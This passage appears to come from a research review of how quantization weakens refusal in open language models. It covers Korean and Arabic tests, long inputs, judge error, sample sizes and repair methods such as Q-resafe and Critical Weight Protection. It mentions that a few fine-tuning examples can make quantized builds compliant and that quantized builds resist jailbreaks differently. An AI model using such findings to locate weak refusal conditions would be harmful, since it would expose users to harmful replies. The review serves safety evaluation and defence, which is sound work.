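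The second calculation assumes that r doesn't change, which may be wrong. Gemini-3-flash carried out 45% of the plainly stated requests at 64,000 tokens, so it was still finding many of them but no longer refusing reliably. A quantized model would become more dangerous if its ability to refuse declined faster than its ability to retrieve, and neither a needle test nor a safety test on short prompts would detect this.

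A safety classifier that screens inputs commits a safety failure whenever it misses a harmful passage, but the passage may cause no harm if the chat model misses it too. Quantizing only the classifier could therefore be riskier on long inputs than quantizing both models.

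## Would English tests at moderate precision miss these losses?

English safety tests of a full-precision model, or of a good four-bit copy, probably predict fairly well how a four-bit GGUF build will respond to harmful requests in English. They would miss most of the drop in safe replies in Korean and Arabic, though in some models most of that drop is present before quantization. How much the tests miss overall depends on how many people run builds below four bits, in other languages or on long inputs, and no good figures exist for that.

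### What people run

Four bits is the usual default for local use. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadhwal and Vedak, 2026) reports that Ollama downloads a Q4_K_M file when a user asks for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B without naming a format. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) recommends Q4_K_M for community deployments, and the ready-made commands on Hugging Face's *Qwen3 4B GGUF* page also load it.

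Download counts show that many people use these tools, but not which builds they choose. Ollama's library page lists 114.1 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 85 million of DeepSeek-R1, but doesn't break them down by format. Hugging Face has no standard label for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that quantized models made up 1.1% of Hugging Face downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The sample includes image and speech models, and text generators received about a fifth of the downloads in 2025, so the quantized share among chat models was probably well above 12%. Many quantized models come from someone other than the original developer. For example, lmstudio-community, a volunteer group that repackages models, received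 16.4% of all downloads of models released in the year to August 2025.

Some users go below four bits because they lack the memory for larger builds. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists three builds of Qwen3.8-27B: 29.0 GB at eight bits, 17.6 GB at four and 7.3 GB at a nominal two. Only the smallest fits on a 12 GB graphics card. Someone with that card could instead run a smaller model at four bits, and nobody knows how often people make each choice.

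People who use an open model through a hosting company may not know its precision. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, cites a method that compares a hosted model's outputs with those of a reference copy to detect changes such as quantization. The paper also cites a study that found such checks unreliable. Even knowing which file is stored isn't enough, because Ferrara points out that two identical files can run at different precision, depending on the software that does the arithmetic.

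A developer that releases the four-bit model itself, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.6, can run its safety tests on the same weights that people download. If it does, the results apply directly to the downloaded model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also circulates as a 63 GB file in the four-bit format MXFP4.

Google has released a four-bit Gemma build made with quantization-aware training, but its outputs still differ from those of the 16-bit model. *QUASAR* (2026) reports that the two ranked the same token first 93.5% of the time, compared with 89.8% for plain rounding to the same format. Safety results from the 16-bit model are therefore better evidence about Google's build than about a plain conversion, but they don't replace testing the build itself.

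### What developers and distributors test

Singh and colleagues know of no standard model card that reports benchmark results for quantized builds beside those for the original. *K2-Horizon*, published a month later, comes close. Its developers compared their own GGUF builds, from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, with the 16-bit model. The benchmarks they used measure ability in areas such as mathematics, programming and science, so they would not reveal a change in refusal.

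Distributors may not check whether a file works at all. None of the download sites that Patodiya examined documented such a test. Patodiya ran 305 builds from Ollama's official library on programming tasks and found seven that were essentially useless, solving at most 6 of 164. All seven were two- or three-bit builds of models with up to four billion parameters, a group of 48 builds in total. They produced text at normal speed, so a user might not notice the problem immediately.

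Developers' safety tests also cover fewer languages than their models support. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. The count dates from May 2025, and coverage may have improved since.

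An average over several languages can also hide a serious failure. Yong and colleagues reanalysed published harmlessness scores for Vicuna, an early open chat model. Vicuna scored 94.0 in English and 69.3 on average across ten languages, but only 18.4 in Bengali. They recommend reporting the worst language as well as the average.

The independent audits of quantized models have similar gaps. Kadadekar's comparison of formats uses only English prompts and includes no multi-turn attacks. Al Hakim and colleagues tested refusal in three languages, but only on short prompts and at four bits or more.

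### How much could an English test miss?

English tests would probably not miss much for someone using Q4_K_M in English. No Q4_K_M build in Kadadekar's tests changed its judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, and Kaya found no clear shift in either model tested in that format. This applies to typical builds but is not guaranteed for every build, since one of Kadadekar's six still failed the full set of safety checks.

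In another language, the size of the error depends on how safe the model was in that language before quantization. The table uses Al Hakim and colleagues' results to show how far off the 16-bit model's English rate of safe replies is as an estimate for its GPTQ build in Arabic.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, English, 16 bits (%) | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Safe replies, Arabic, 16 bits (%) | 31.9 | 81.4 |
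| Safe replies, Arabic, GPTQ (%) | 15.4 | 72.3 |
| Total overestimate (points) | 67.9 | 14.8 |
| Part due to language alone (points) | 51.4 | 5.7 |
| Part added by quantization (points) | 16.5 | 9.1 |

For Llama, three-quarters of the error is unrelated to quantization, and testing the original model in Arabic would reveal it. For Qwen, quantization accounts for more than half of the error. As developers make their models safer in more languages, quantization may therefore account for a larger share of what they miss by testing only the original model, even if the total error shrinks.

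These figures come from GPTQ, which did more damage in Korean and Arabic than the other methods. Nobody appears to have measured refusal in either language under Q4_K_M, the format most local users get by default. If Q4_K_M changes refusal as little in those languages as it does in English, testing the original model in each language would be nearly enough.

### Testing for a disproportionate loss

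A lower score in Arabic after quantization doesn't show that Arabic lost more than English. The comparison has to subtract the English change:

extra change = (build − original in Arabic) − (build − original in English)

This removes any effect that quantization has equally in both languages. It also removes a fixed difference in difficulty between the two sets of prompts, because each build is compared with its own original. The table applies the formula to the GPTQ results, in percentage points.

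| Model and language | Safe replies | Harmful replies | Invalid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Korean | −7.5 | +6.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemma, Arabic | −1.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Llama, Korean | −3.8 | −9.0 | +12.8 |
| Llama, Arabic | −11.9 | −9.4 | +21.5 |
| Qwen, Korean | −6.7 | +3.0 | +3.7 |
| Qwen, Arabic | −9.0 | +2.9 | +6.1 |

In all six comparisons, safe replies fell more outside English than in English, but harmful replies rose more in only three. For Llama, the two measures again give opposite results.

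The formula still can't separate a loss of safety from a loss of ability. Separating them requires a control, ideally a harmless request in the same language that matches each harmful one in length and form. Al Hakim and colleagues had no harmless requests in Arabic, but suppose Qwen's GPTQ build showed an extra loss of 6.1 points in useful replies to such requests, a figure taken from the rise in invalid replies. Loss of ability would then account for about two-thirds of the 9.0-point extra loss of safe replies, leaving about 3 points to attribute to refusal itself.

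Singh and colleagues used similar controls when they asked 27 quantized models to define 429 rare English words. In models with fewer than two billion parameters, two-bit builds gave 20 to 67% fewer correct definitions than the originals. To check whether the damaged models were simply worse at defining words in general, they repeated the test with 100 common words. Accuracy fell more on rare words in all eight of the small models they compared, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The small builds could usually still write sentences containing the rare words, even when they could no longer define them.

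Their results also suggest that perplexity is a poor control for ability. Quantization raised perplexity by similar amounts in two two-bit builds (44.7% and 47.6%), but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%.

### Why separate losses can't simply be added

Researchers have mostly measured the effects of low precision, language and input length separately. Adding the three losses together could greatly underestimate or overestimate the risk of a three-bit build reading a long document in Korean.

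The margin formula shows why. Suppose that removing one bit, switching from English to Korean, and adding a long document each halve a refusal's margin relative to the rounding noise. The table shows the share of refusals that would flip in a model that starts with wide margins and in one that starts with narrow margins.

| Starting margin | No changes | One change | Estimate from adding three effects | All three changes |
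|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s | 0.003% | 2.3% | 7% | 31% |
| 1s | 16% | 31% | 61% | 45% |

When margins are wide, each change looks minor when tested alone, but together they flip more than four times as many refusals as the sum of their separate effects. But when margins are narrow, many refusals have already flipped, so the sum is too high. Halving is an assumption, because nobody has measured how language or length affects the refusal margin in a chat model.

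Lower precision can also weaken a model's abilities, which could reduce harmful replies in Korean even as they increase in English. Llama-3.1-8B started with only 15.2% safe replies in Korean, so that rate could fall by at most 15.2 percentage points. Finding the combined effect therefore requires testing the conditions together.

### How many prompts are enough?

Testing many combinations takes a lot of prompts, because quantization changes some labels in each direction even when the overall rate stays the same. For a test that gives the same prompts to the original and the build, the number needed is approximately

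n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

Here d is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction, and δ is the net shift in the rate. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift.

In Kaya's main test, between 8.0% and 18.5% of labels changed at four bits. For Q4_K_M, the figures were 11.5% and 15.8%. If d, the share of labels that change, is 15%, a 5-point shift means that 10% of labels change one way and 5% the other. Detecting that shift takes about 470 prompts.

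| Labels that change | 3-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 700 prompts | 250 | 60 |
| 15% | 1,310 prompts | 470 | 120 |
| 30% | 2,610 prompts | 940 | 230 |

The bottom row may be more realistic for badly damaged builds. In Llama's GPTQ build, for example, invalid Arabic replies rose by 23 percentage points, so at least 23% of labels must have changed.

MultiJail has 315 prompts per language. If 15% of labels change, a single run through them has only a 63% chance of detecting a 5-point shift, and an 80% chance requires a shift of about 6 points. Most of the changes in harmful replies in Korean and Arabic under GPTQ were no larger than that. Al Hakim and colleagues ran each prompt three times, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but doesn't add new requests. Ferrara's eight-language stereotype test has only 40 items per language,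 too few to detect even a 15-point shift reliably at the same rate of changed labels.

Kaya's work shows how a small sample can mislead. On the first 150 prompts, harmful replies rose by 4.7 points in the real four-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, but by only 0.7 points in a reconstruction he made by adding the four-bit build's rounding error to the 16-bit weights. On all 562 prompts, the two rises were close. Anyone who had stopped at 150 prompts might have concluded that the reconstruction had failed.

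A study covering three precisions, ten languages and three input lengths would have 90 combinations and need about 42,000 replies from quantized builds of a single model. It would need only 14,000 more from the original model, because the same replies can be compared with all three precisions. About four or five of the 90 tests would also be expected to show a significant shift by chance, so the study would need a stricter significance threshold and still more prompts.

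Even this tests only whether each build differs from its original. Detecting that Korean lost 5 points more than English takes about 940 prompts in each language, because the measured change in each language is subject to chance variation. Translating the same requests into every language might reduce that number a little, if the same requests tend to flip in each.

Testing with prompts from a typical mix of users instead would not solve the problem. If the rate of harmful replies rises by 5 percentage points for a tenth of users and doesn't change for the rest, the average rises by half a point. Detecting that half-point rise would take about 47,000 prompts, while 470 prompts from the affected group would be enough to detect the 5-point rise.

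### Judges in other languages

An LLM judge that misses harmful replies also understates any increase in them. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for the original and the build, then

measured change = (c − f) × true change

where c is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly labels harmful. Kaya's figures for Qwen2.5-3B imply that, measured against his own labels, his judge caught about half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. A true rise of 10 points would therefore look like 4.5. That was in English. With a judge that caught 30% in Korean and wrongly flagged 10%, the same rise would look like 2 points, and quantization would seem to do less harm in Korean than in English.

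The error can go in the opposite direction if quantization changes how often the judge is wrong. Suppose 80% of a model's Arabic replies are not harmful, both before and after quantization, but the quantized model's replies are more garbled and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones instead of 4%. The measured rate of harmful replies would rise by nearly 5 points, even though the true rate stayed the same.

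There is little direct evidence on how accurate safety judges are in each language. On Ferrara's eight-language stereotype test, the 85% agreement between Claude and Gemini corresponds to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Researchers often treat 0.8 as good and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The test had only about 20 answers per language, too few to show whether the judges were worse in some languages than in others.

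Limits on reply length could make judges less reliable outside English. Kaya cut replies off after 128 tokens. His labels differed from the judge's on 27.9% of the replies that reached the limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it. In a language that needs twice as many tokens for the same sentence, a reply would reach the limit after half as much text, so more replies would stop before it was clear whether the model would help. Setting the limit by the amount of text, or letting replies finish, would avoid this.

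Kaya's main judge was itself a four-bit model. If quantization damages Korean more than English, as it often does in smaller models, the judge would probably also make more mistakes on Korean replies than on English ones, and its errors would be hard to tell apart from those of the model it was judging.

The best check is to have fluent speakers label a sample of replies from both the original model and the quantized build without knowing which one produced each reply. Kaya labelled 800 replies for one test in English. In Marchisio and colleagues' study of general ability, human raters reported much larger losses in Japanese than automatic tests measured, so labels from English speakers are not a good substitute.

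### Screening for changes in refusal wording

Kadadekar proposes a cheaper way to decide which builds need a full safety test. Chat models tend to begin refusals with the same few phrases, and the builds that lost the most refusals also began to vary these openings more. His Refusal Template Stability Index, or RTSI, combines four changes between a build and its original. These are the share of replies with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the replies are spread over different openings, and the average length of refusals:

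RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of one change, scaled from 0 to 1 across all the builds in the study. Each weight w depends on how closely that change tracked the loss of refusals. A build that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk.

The index classified 23 of 45 quantized builds as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for testing. Those 22 included all ten builds in which refusal fell by at least 10 points with little or no loss of quality. The share of unique openings alone would have flagged nine of the ten, so the other three measures added one build.

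This is weaker evidence than the perfect score suggests. Kadadekar chose the weights and the cutoff using the same 45 builds. He recalculated the weights with each build left out in turn and got the same result, but other builds of the same model remained in the data each time. Leaving out whole models would be a better check. With only ten dangerous builds, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%.

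The index also doesn't distinguish among the AWQ and GPTQ builds. It flagged all 11, including the two Qwen2.5-7B builds that passed the direct safety checks. Sending every AWQ and GPTQ build for testing would have found seven of the ten dangerous builds without measuring anything first.

The screen mainly saves the work of judging replies. It still requires replies to harmful requests from both the original model and the build, the same ones that a direct test of refusal would use.

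A model's wording can also change while it keeps refusing. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues deleted part of the KV cache, many replies still declined the request but without the standard refusal phrases, and RTSI would probably flag such a model. Missing a harmful reply is more dangerous than this kind of false alarm. Many of the replies Kaya labelled began like a refusal and then started to help, so a screen that looks mainly at openings could miss them.

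The screen would need new calibration for other languages, because common refusal phrases differ between languages, as does the number of tokens in a refusal of the same length. If a build began to refuse Korean requests in English, for example, the screen would register a sharp change in wording even though the build refused just as often. Kadadekar warns against applying the cutoffs to a new set-up without recalibrating them. Recalibrating them for Korean would require builds whose loss of refusal in Korean had already been measured.

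## Can the losses be reduced?

Several methods make quantized models safer or more fluent, but most of the evidence comes from English tests or perplexity. Extra preference training produced the largest drop in harmful replies, though only in English. Another method raised safety in Korean and Arabic, but in one model the gain was far larger than the method's design can explain. An eight-bit build is the simplest remedy for anyone with enough memory, because it avoids most of the loss.

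### Keeping important weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues proposed Critical Weight Protection, which rounds only some of a model's weights. To choose them, they run 128 examples from AdvBench through the original model and compute each weight's gradient, which shows how much a small change in that weight would change the model's error. They square the gradients, average them, and subtract the same average for 128 ordinary requests:

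safety score = (average squared gradient, harmful) − β × (average squared gradient, ordinary)

In the main tests, β is 1. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the 60% of weights with the highest total scores at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to four bits with AWQ.

Squared gradients are a sensible way to choose which weights to leave unrounded. In the margin model, each weight adds rounding noise variance in proportion to its squared sensitivity, so leaving the most sensitive weights unrounded should remove the most noise. Leaving a random 60% of weights unrounded would lower the noise scale by only 37%, about as much as adding two-thirds of a bit to every weight.

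The table shows the share of safe replies on MultiJail.

| Model and language | Original (%) | AWQ (%) | AWQ with protection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

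All six protected builds gave more safe replies than the original models. This is surprising, because a method that preserves weights should at best reproduce the original's behaviour, apart from noise.

Llama's results are the hardest to explain. The protected build's share of safe replies in Korean was 51 percentage points higher than the original's, but only 26% of the original's Korean replies were unsafe. Even if all of those became safe, roughly 25 points must have come from replies that had been unintelligible or irrelevant. The same calculation for Arabic gives 36 points. The protected build would therefore have to write much more coherent Korean and Arabic than the original, even though the method selects weights using English requests.

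A jump like this could come from a difference in the test set-up, such as the chat format or sampling settings, or from a build that gives a stock refusal to almost anything in Korean or Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in either language, and they report the share of invalid replies only for unprotected builds, so we can't tell which explanation is right. In English, the protected Llama won 74.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a general helpfulness test, while the original won 66.8%. This result makes blanket refusal in English unlikely, but it isn't evidence about Korean.

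Chen and colleagues tried a similar idea on Llama-2-7B, keeping safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounding the others to four. They tested the quantized model in English under six sampling settings. As expected, it complied with 18 to 31% of harmful requests, almost the same as the original model's 18 to 30%, while a version quantized with plain AWQ complied with 30 to 42%. Protecting weights probably prevents some loss of safety, but Llama's gains in Korean and Arabic need another explanation.

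Protection also uses a lot of memory. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at four gives an average of

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

Al Hakim and colleagues also tried keeping 40% and 20% of the weights intact, which averages 8.8 and 6.4 bits, but only with Llama and only on English safety tests. The 20% build complied with 6.7% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, compared with 9.0% under plain AWQ, or seven fewer requests out of 300. Its accuracy on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions was about 2 points lower than under plain AWQ, despite having more intact weights.

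None of these builds averages less than four bits per weight. A build that averages four bits could keep only about one weight in seven at 16 bits, even if it stored the rest at two bits, and nobody has shown that protecting so few weights would be enough.

### Training the quantized model to refuse again

Chen and colleagues' main repair method, Q-resafe, retrains the quantized model. They give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one, then label the original's reply as preferred and the quantized model's as dispreferred. No human has to rate the replies. Training uses direct preference optimization, whose loss for each pair of replies is

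loss = −log σ(β × (new margin − old margin))

The margin is the log-probability of the preferred reply minus the log-probability of the other reply, before training (old) and after (new). σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls as the margin grows, so training directly widens the kind of gap that rounding can erase.

Q-resafe updates only the weights that seem most important for safety, by default the top 60%. It ranks weights by the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient, and repeats the ranking during training. It then rounds the updates to the quantized model's low-precision format, so the repaired model stays small.

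The next table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests after training on ordinary conversations. The original complied with 0.3%.

| Precision | Safest method without repair (%) | Q-resafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 bits | 16.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 bits | 25.4 | 5.9 |
| 2 bits | 36.9 | 12.4 |

This is the best evidence that refusal can be restored below four bits, although the two-bit build still complied with harmful requests about forty times as often as the original. The repair also held up fairly well against ten training examples designed to make the model compliant. With those examples, the four-bit build complied with 13.6% of harmful requests, compared with 75 to 83% for the other methods that involve training.

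Most of the improvement comes from preference training rather than from selecting which weights to update. Updating every weight gave a compliance rate of 1.6%, compared with 1.8% for updating 60% of them, and a slightly higher score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. Ordinary preference training did as well as Q-resafe on two kinds of quantized model. Selecting weights mainly saved time, cutting training from 2.1 GPU-hours to 1.2. Updating only 20% was faster still but left compliance at 13.9%.

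The repaired four-bit model scored 69.7% on AlpacaEval, against the original's 71.4%, so it kept most of its general usefulness and had not started refusing everything. But Chen and colleagues didn't include a test like XSTest, with harmless requests that sound alarming, and extra refusals would be most likely to appear there.

They also tested only in English. The same training could use Korean prompts, but the original model's replies would often be poor examples to learn from. The 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to only 15% of harmful Korean requests, so a build that imitated it perfectly would be no safer. Chen and colleagues suggest that another well-aligned model could supply the preferred replies when the original isn't available. Languages in which the original is unsafe would require a safer model even if the original were available.

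### Preserving safety while rounding

A different approach is to change what the quantization method tries to preserve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, start from a family of methods that transform the weights W and inputs X before rounding them:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The transformation T cancels out at full precision, but a good choice of T produces numbers that round with less error. Most methods choose T to keep the quantized model's output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues' method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, also pushes the output away from that of the base model, the version that existed before chat and safety training:

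loss = D(chat model, build) − 0.75 × D(base model, build)

D measures how much two models' token probabilities differ. The second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most, since safety training should have had the most effect there. The method requires only 128 samples of ordinary text, with no harmful examples, and a copy of the base model, which developers of open models often release.

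With both weights and activations at four bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.5% on SafetyBench without the second term and 60.1% with it, compared with 62.6% for the original model. The gain over the best competing method was smaller for Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points). The 60.1% was close to the best score among the settings Wee and colleagues tried, and nearby settings scored 1 or 2 points lower.

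SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety, so a good score doesn't show that a model refuses harmful requests. Wee and colleagues tested refusal directly only on Qwen2-7B, where their quantized version resisted jailbreaks better than the alternatives. Their results also complicate the claim that ordinary quantization harms safety most. When they chose T only to minimize output error, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.4 points on SafetyBench and 6.0 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The contrastive method reduced the SafetyBench loss to 2.5 points but the MMLU loss only to 5.5.

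### Better calibration text

Another option is to calibrate on several languages, which doesn't make the quantized model any larger. In Chimoto and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B under four-bit GPTQ, switching the calibration text from English to a mix of the ten test languages removed 61% of the average rise in perplexity. A sample of 112 languages, which is closer to what a developer would need for a general-purpose model, removed 40%.

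Calibrating on a related language can help when the calibration data lacks the target language. Using isiXhosa instead of English lowered perplexity from 17.8 to 15.7 in Zulu and from 28.5 to 25.6 in Sotho. Adding code and mathematics to the ten-language mix helped a little more. Chimoto and colleagues recommend a balanced mix of languages for GPTQ, and text in the target language for single-language AWQ builds.

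They didn't measure refusal. Multilingual calibration might reduce the number of nonsensical replies in Korean and Arabic, which accounted for most of the safe replies lost at four bits. But better fluency doesn't guarantee more refusals, and a quantized model that was too incoherent to help with a harmful request might become able to help.

Calibration text can also be chosen to preserve a model's margins. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) describes a way to choose text that helps the quantized model keep the original's confidence and its tendency to abstain when unsure, and tests it on eight models. If refusals flip because their margins are narrow, a similar method might protect them. But declining a question for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request, so the method would need to be tested on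 refusals separately.

### Corrections for each language

People who download a finished build usually can't recalibrate it. Thomas developed language-conditional dequantization for this situation. It leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a small correction to each layer's output:

output = W_q x + ½ A B x

W_q is the layer's quantized weight matrix, x is its input, and A and B are two thin matrices trained for one language. Training uses 256 text samples and takes 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. Each language adds about 7 MB to a 3B model, and once the software has identified the language the user is writing in, it switches to the correction for that language.

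Thomas tested this on the three-bit GPTQ models whose perplexity had risen far more in Arabic and Korean than in English. The table shows how much of that rise the corrections removed.

| Language | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 79 | 80 |
| Korean | 75 | 77 |
| Chinese | 71 | 76 |
| Japanese | 70 | 73 |
| Hindi | 83 | 69 |
| Russian | 57 | 72 |
| French | 38 | 54 |
| Spanish | 36 | 52 |

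The paper's headline range of 70 to 83% for non-Latin scripts fits most of these results, but not those for Russian in Qwen or Hindi in Llama. After correction, Qwen's perplexity in Arabic was still 1.7 times the original model's, down from 4.4 times.

Much of the improvement seems to come from extra training in general. A single correction trained on four languages together removed 65% of the rise on average, the same as separate corrections for each language. The separate corrections did better by 9 points in Arabic and 7 in Japanese, but worse by 16 in French. Thomas didn't train a correction for English, so we don't know how much one would have helped there.

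Accuracy recovered much less than perplexity did. On GlobalMMLU, the corrections recovered 28% of the accuracy lost outside English in Qwen and 17% in Llama. Qwen's Korean score, for example, had fallen from 50.0% to 28.1%, and the correction raised it to 35.9%. In a 7B Qwen model, the average recovery was only 8.5%, and larger corrections made accuracy worse.

Thomas didn't measure safety and tested only base models, which haven't had the chat training that teaches refusal. The corrections are trained on ordinary web text, and even harmless fine-tuning can make a model more compliant, so in a chat model they could restore fluent Arabic while weakening refusal. Anyone using them this way would need to test refusal again in each language.

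### Is an eight-bit build simpler?

In a model with 8 billion weights, each bit per weight takes up one gigabyte, so the middle column below also gives the size in gigabytes. These figures leave out scales and, for Critical Weight Protection, the record of which weights stay at 16 bits.

| Build | Bits per weight | Languages in which researchers tested refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit with corrections for eight languages | 3.15 | none |
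| Four-bit with multilingual calibration | 4.0 | none |
| Four-bit with Q-resafe training | 4.0 | English |
| Critical Weight Protection, 20% kept | 6.4 | English |
| Plain eight-bit | 8.0 | English, Korean, Arabic |
| Critical Weight Protection, 40% kept | 8.8 | English |
| Critical Weight Protection, 60% kept | 11.2 | English, Korean, Arabic |

The version of Critical Weight Protection that did well in Korean and Arabic is 40% larger than an eight-bit build. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, the share of safe replies from eight-bit builds fell by an average of only 1.1 points in Korean and 1.5 in Arabic. The larger protected version is therefore worthwhile only if its safety gains over the original model are real.

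The 20% version is smaller than an eight-bit build, but ordinary six-bit files are also an option. Kadadekar's Q6_K builds, at about 6.5 bits per weight, changed the judged refusal rate in English by at most 1.8 points without any special protection.

An eight-bit build doesn't help someone whose hardware has only enough memory for a four-bit one. Multilingual calibration and preference training are more promising for that user because they add almost nothing to the model's memory use. A developer could also combine them, since calibration happens during rounding and preference training happens afterwards. The developer would still need to test the combined build on harmful and harmless requests in each language, and on long inputs. None of these studies measured refusal on long inputs.
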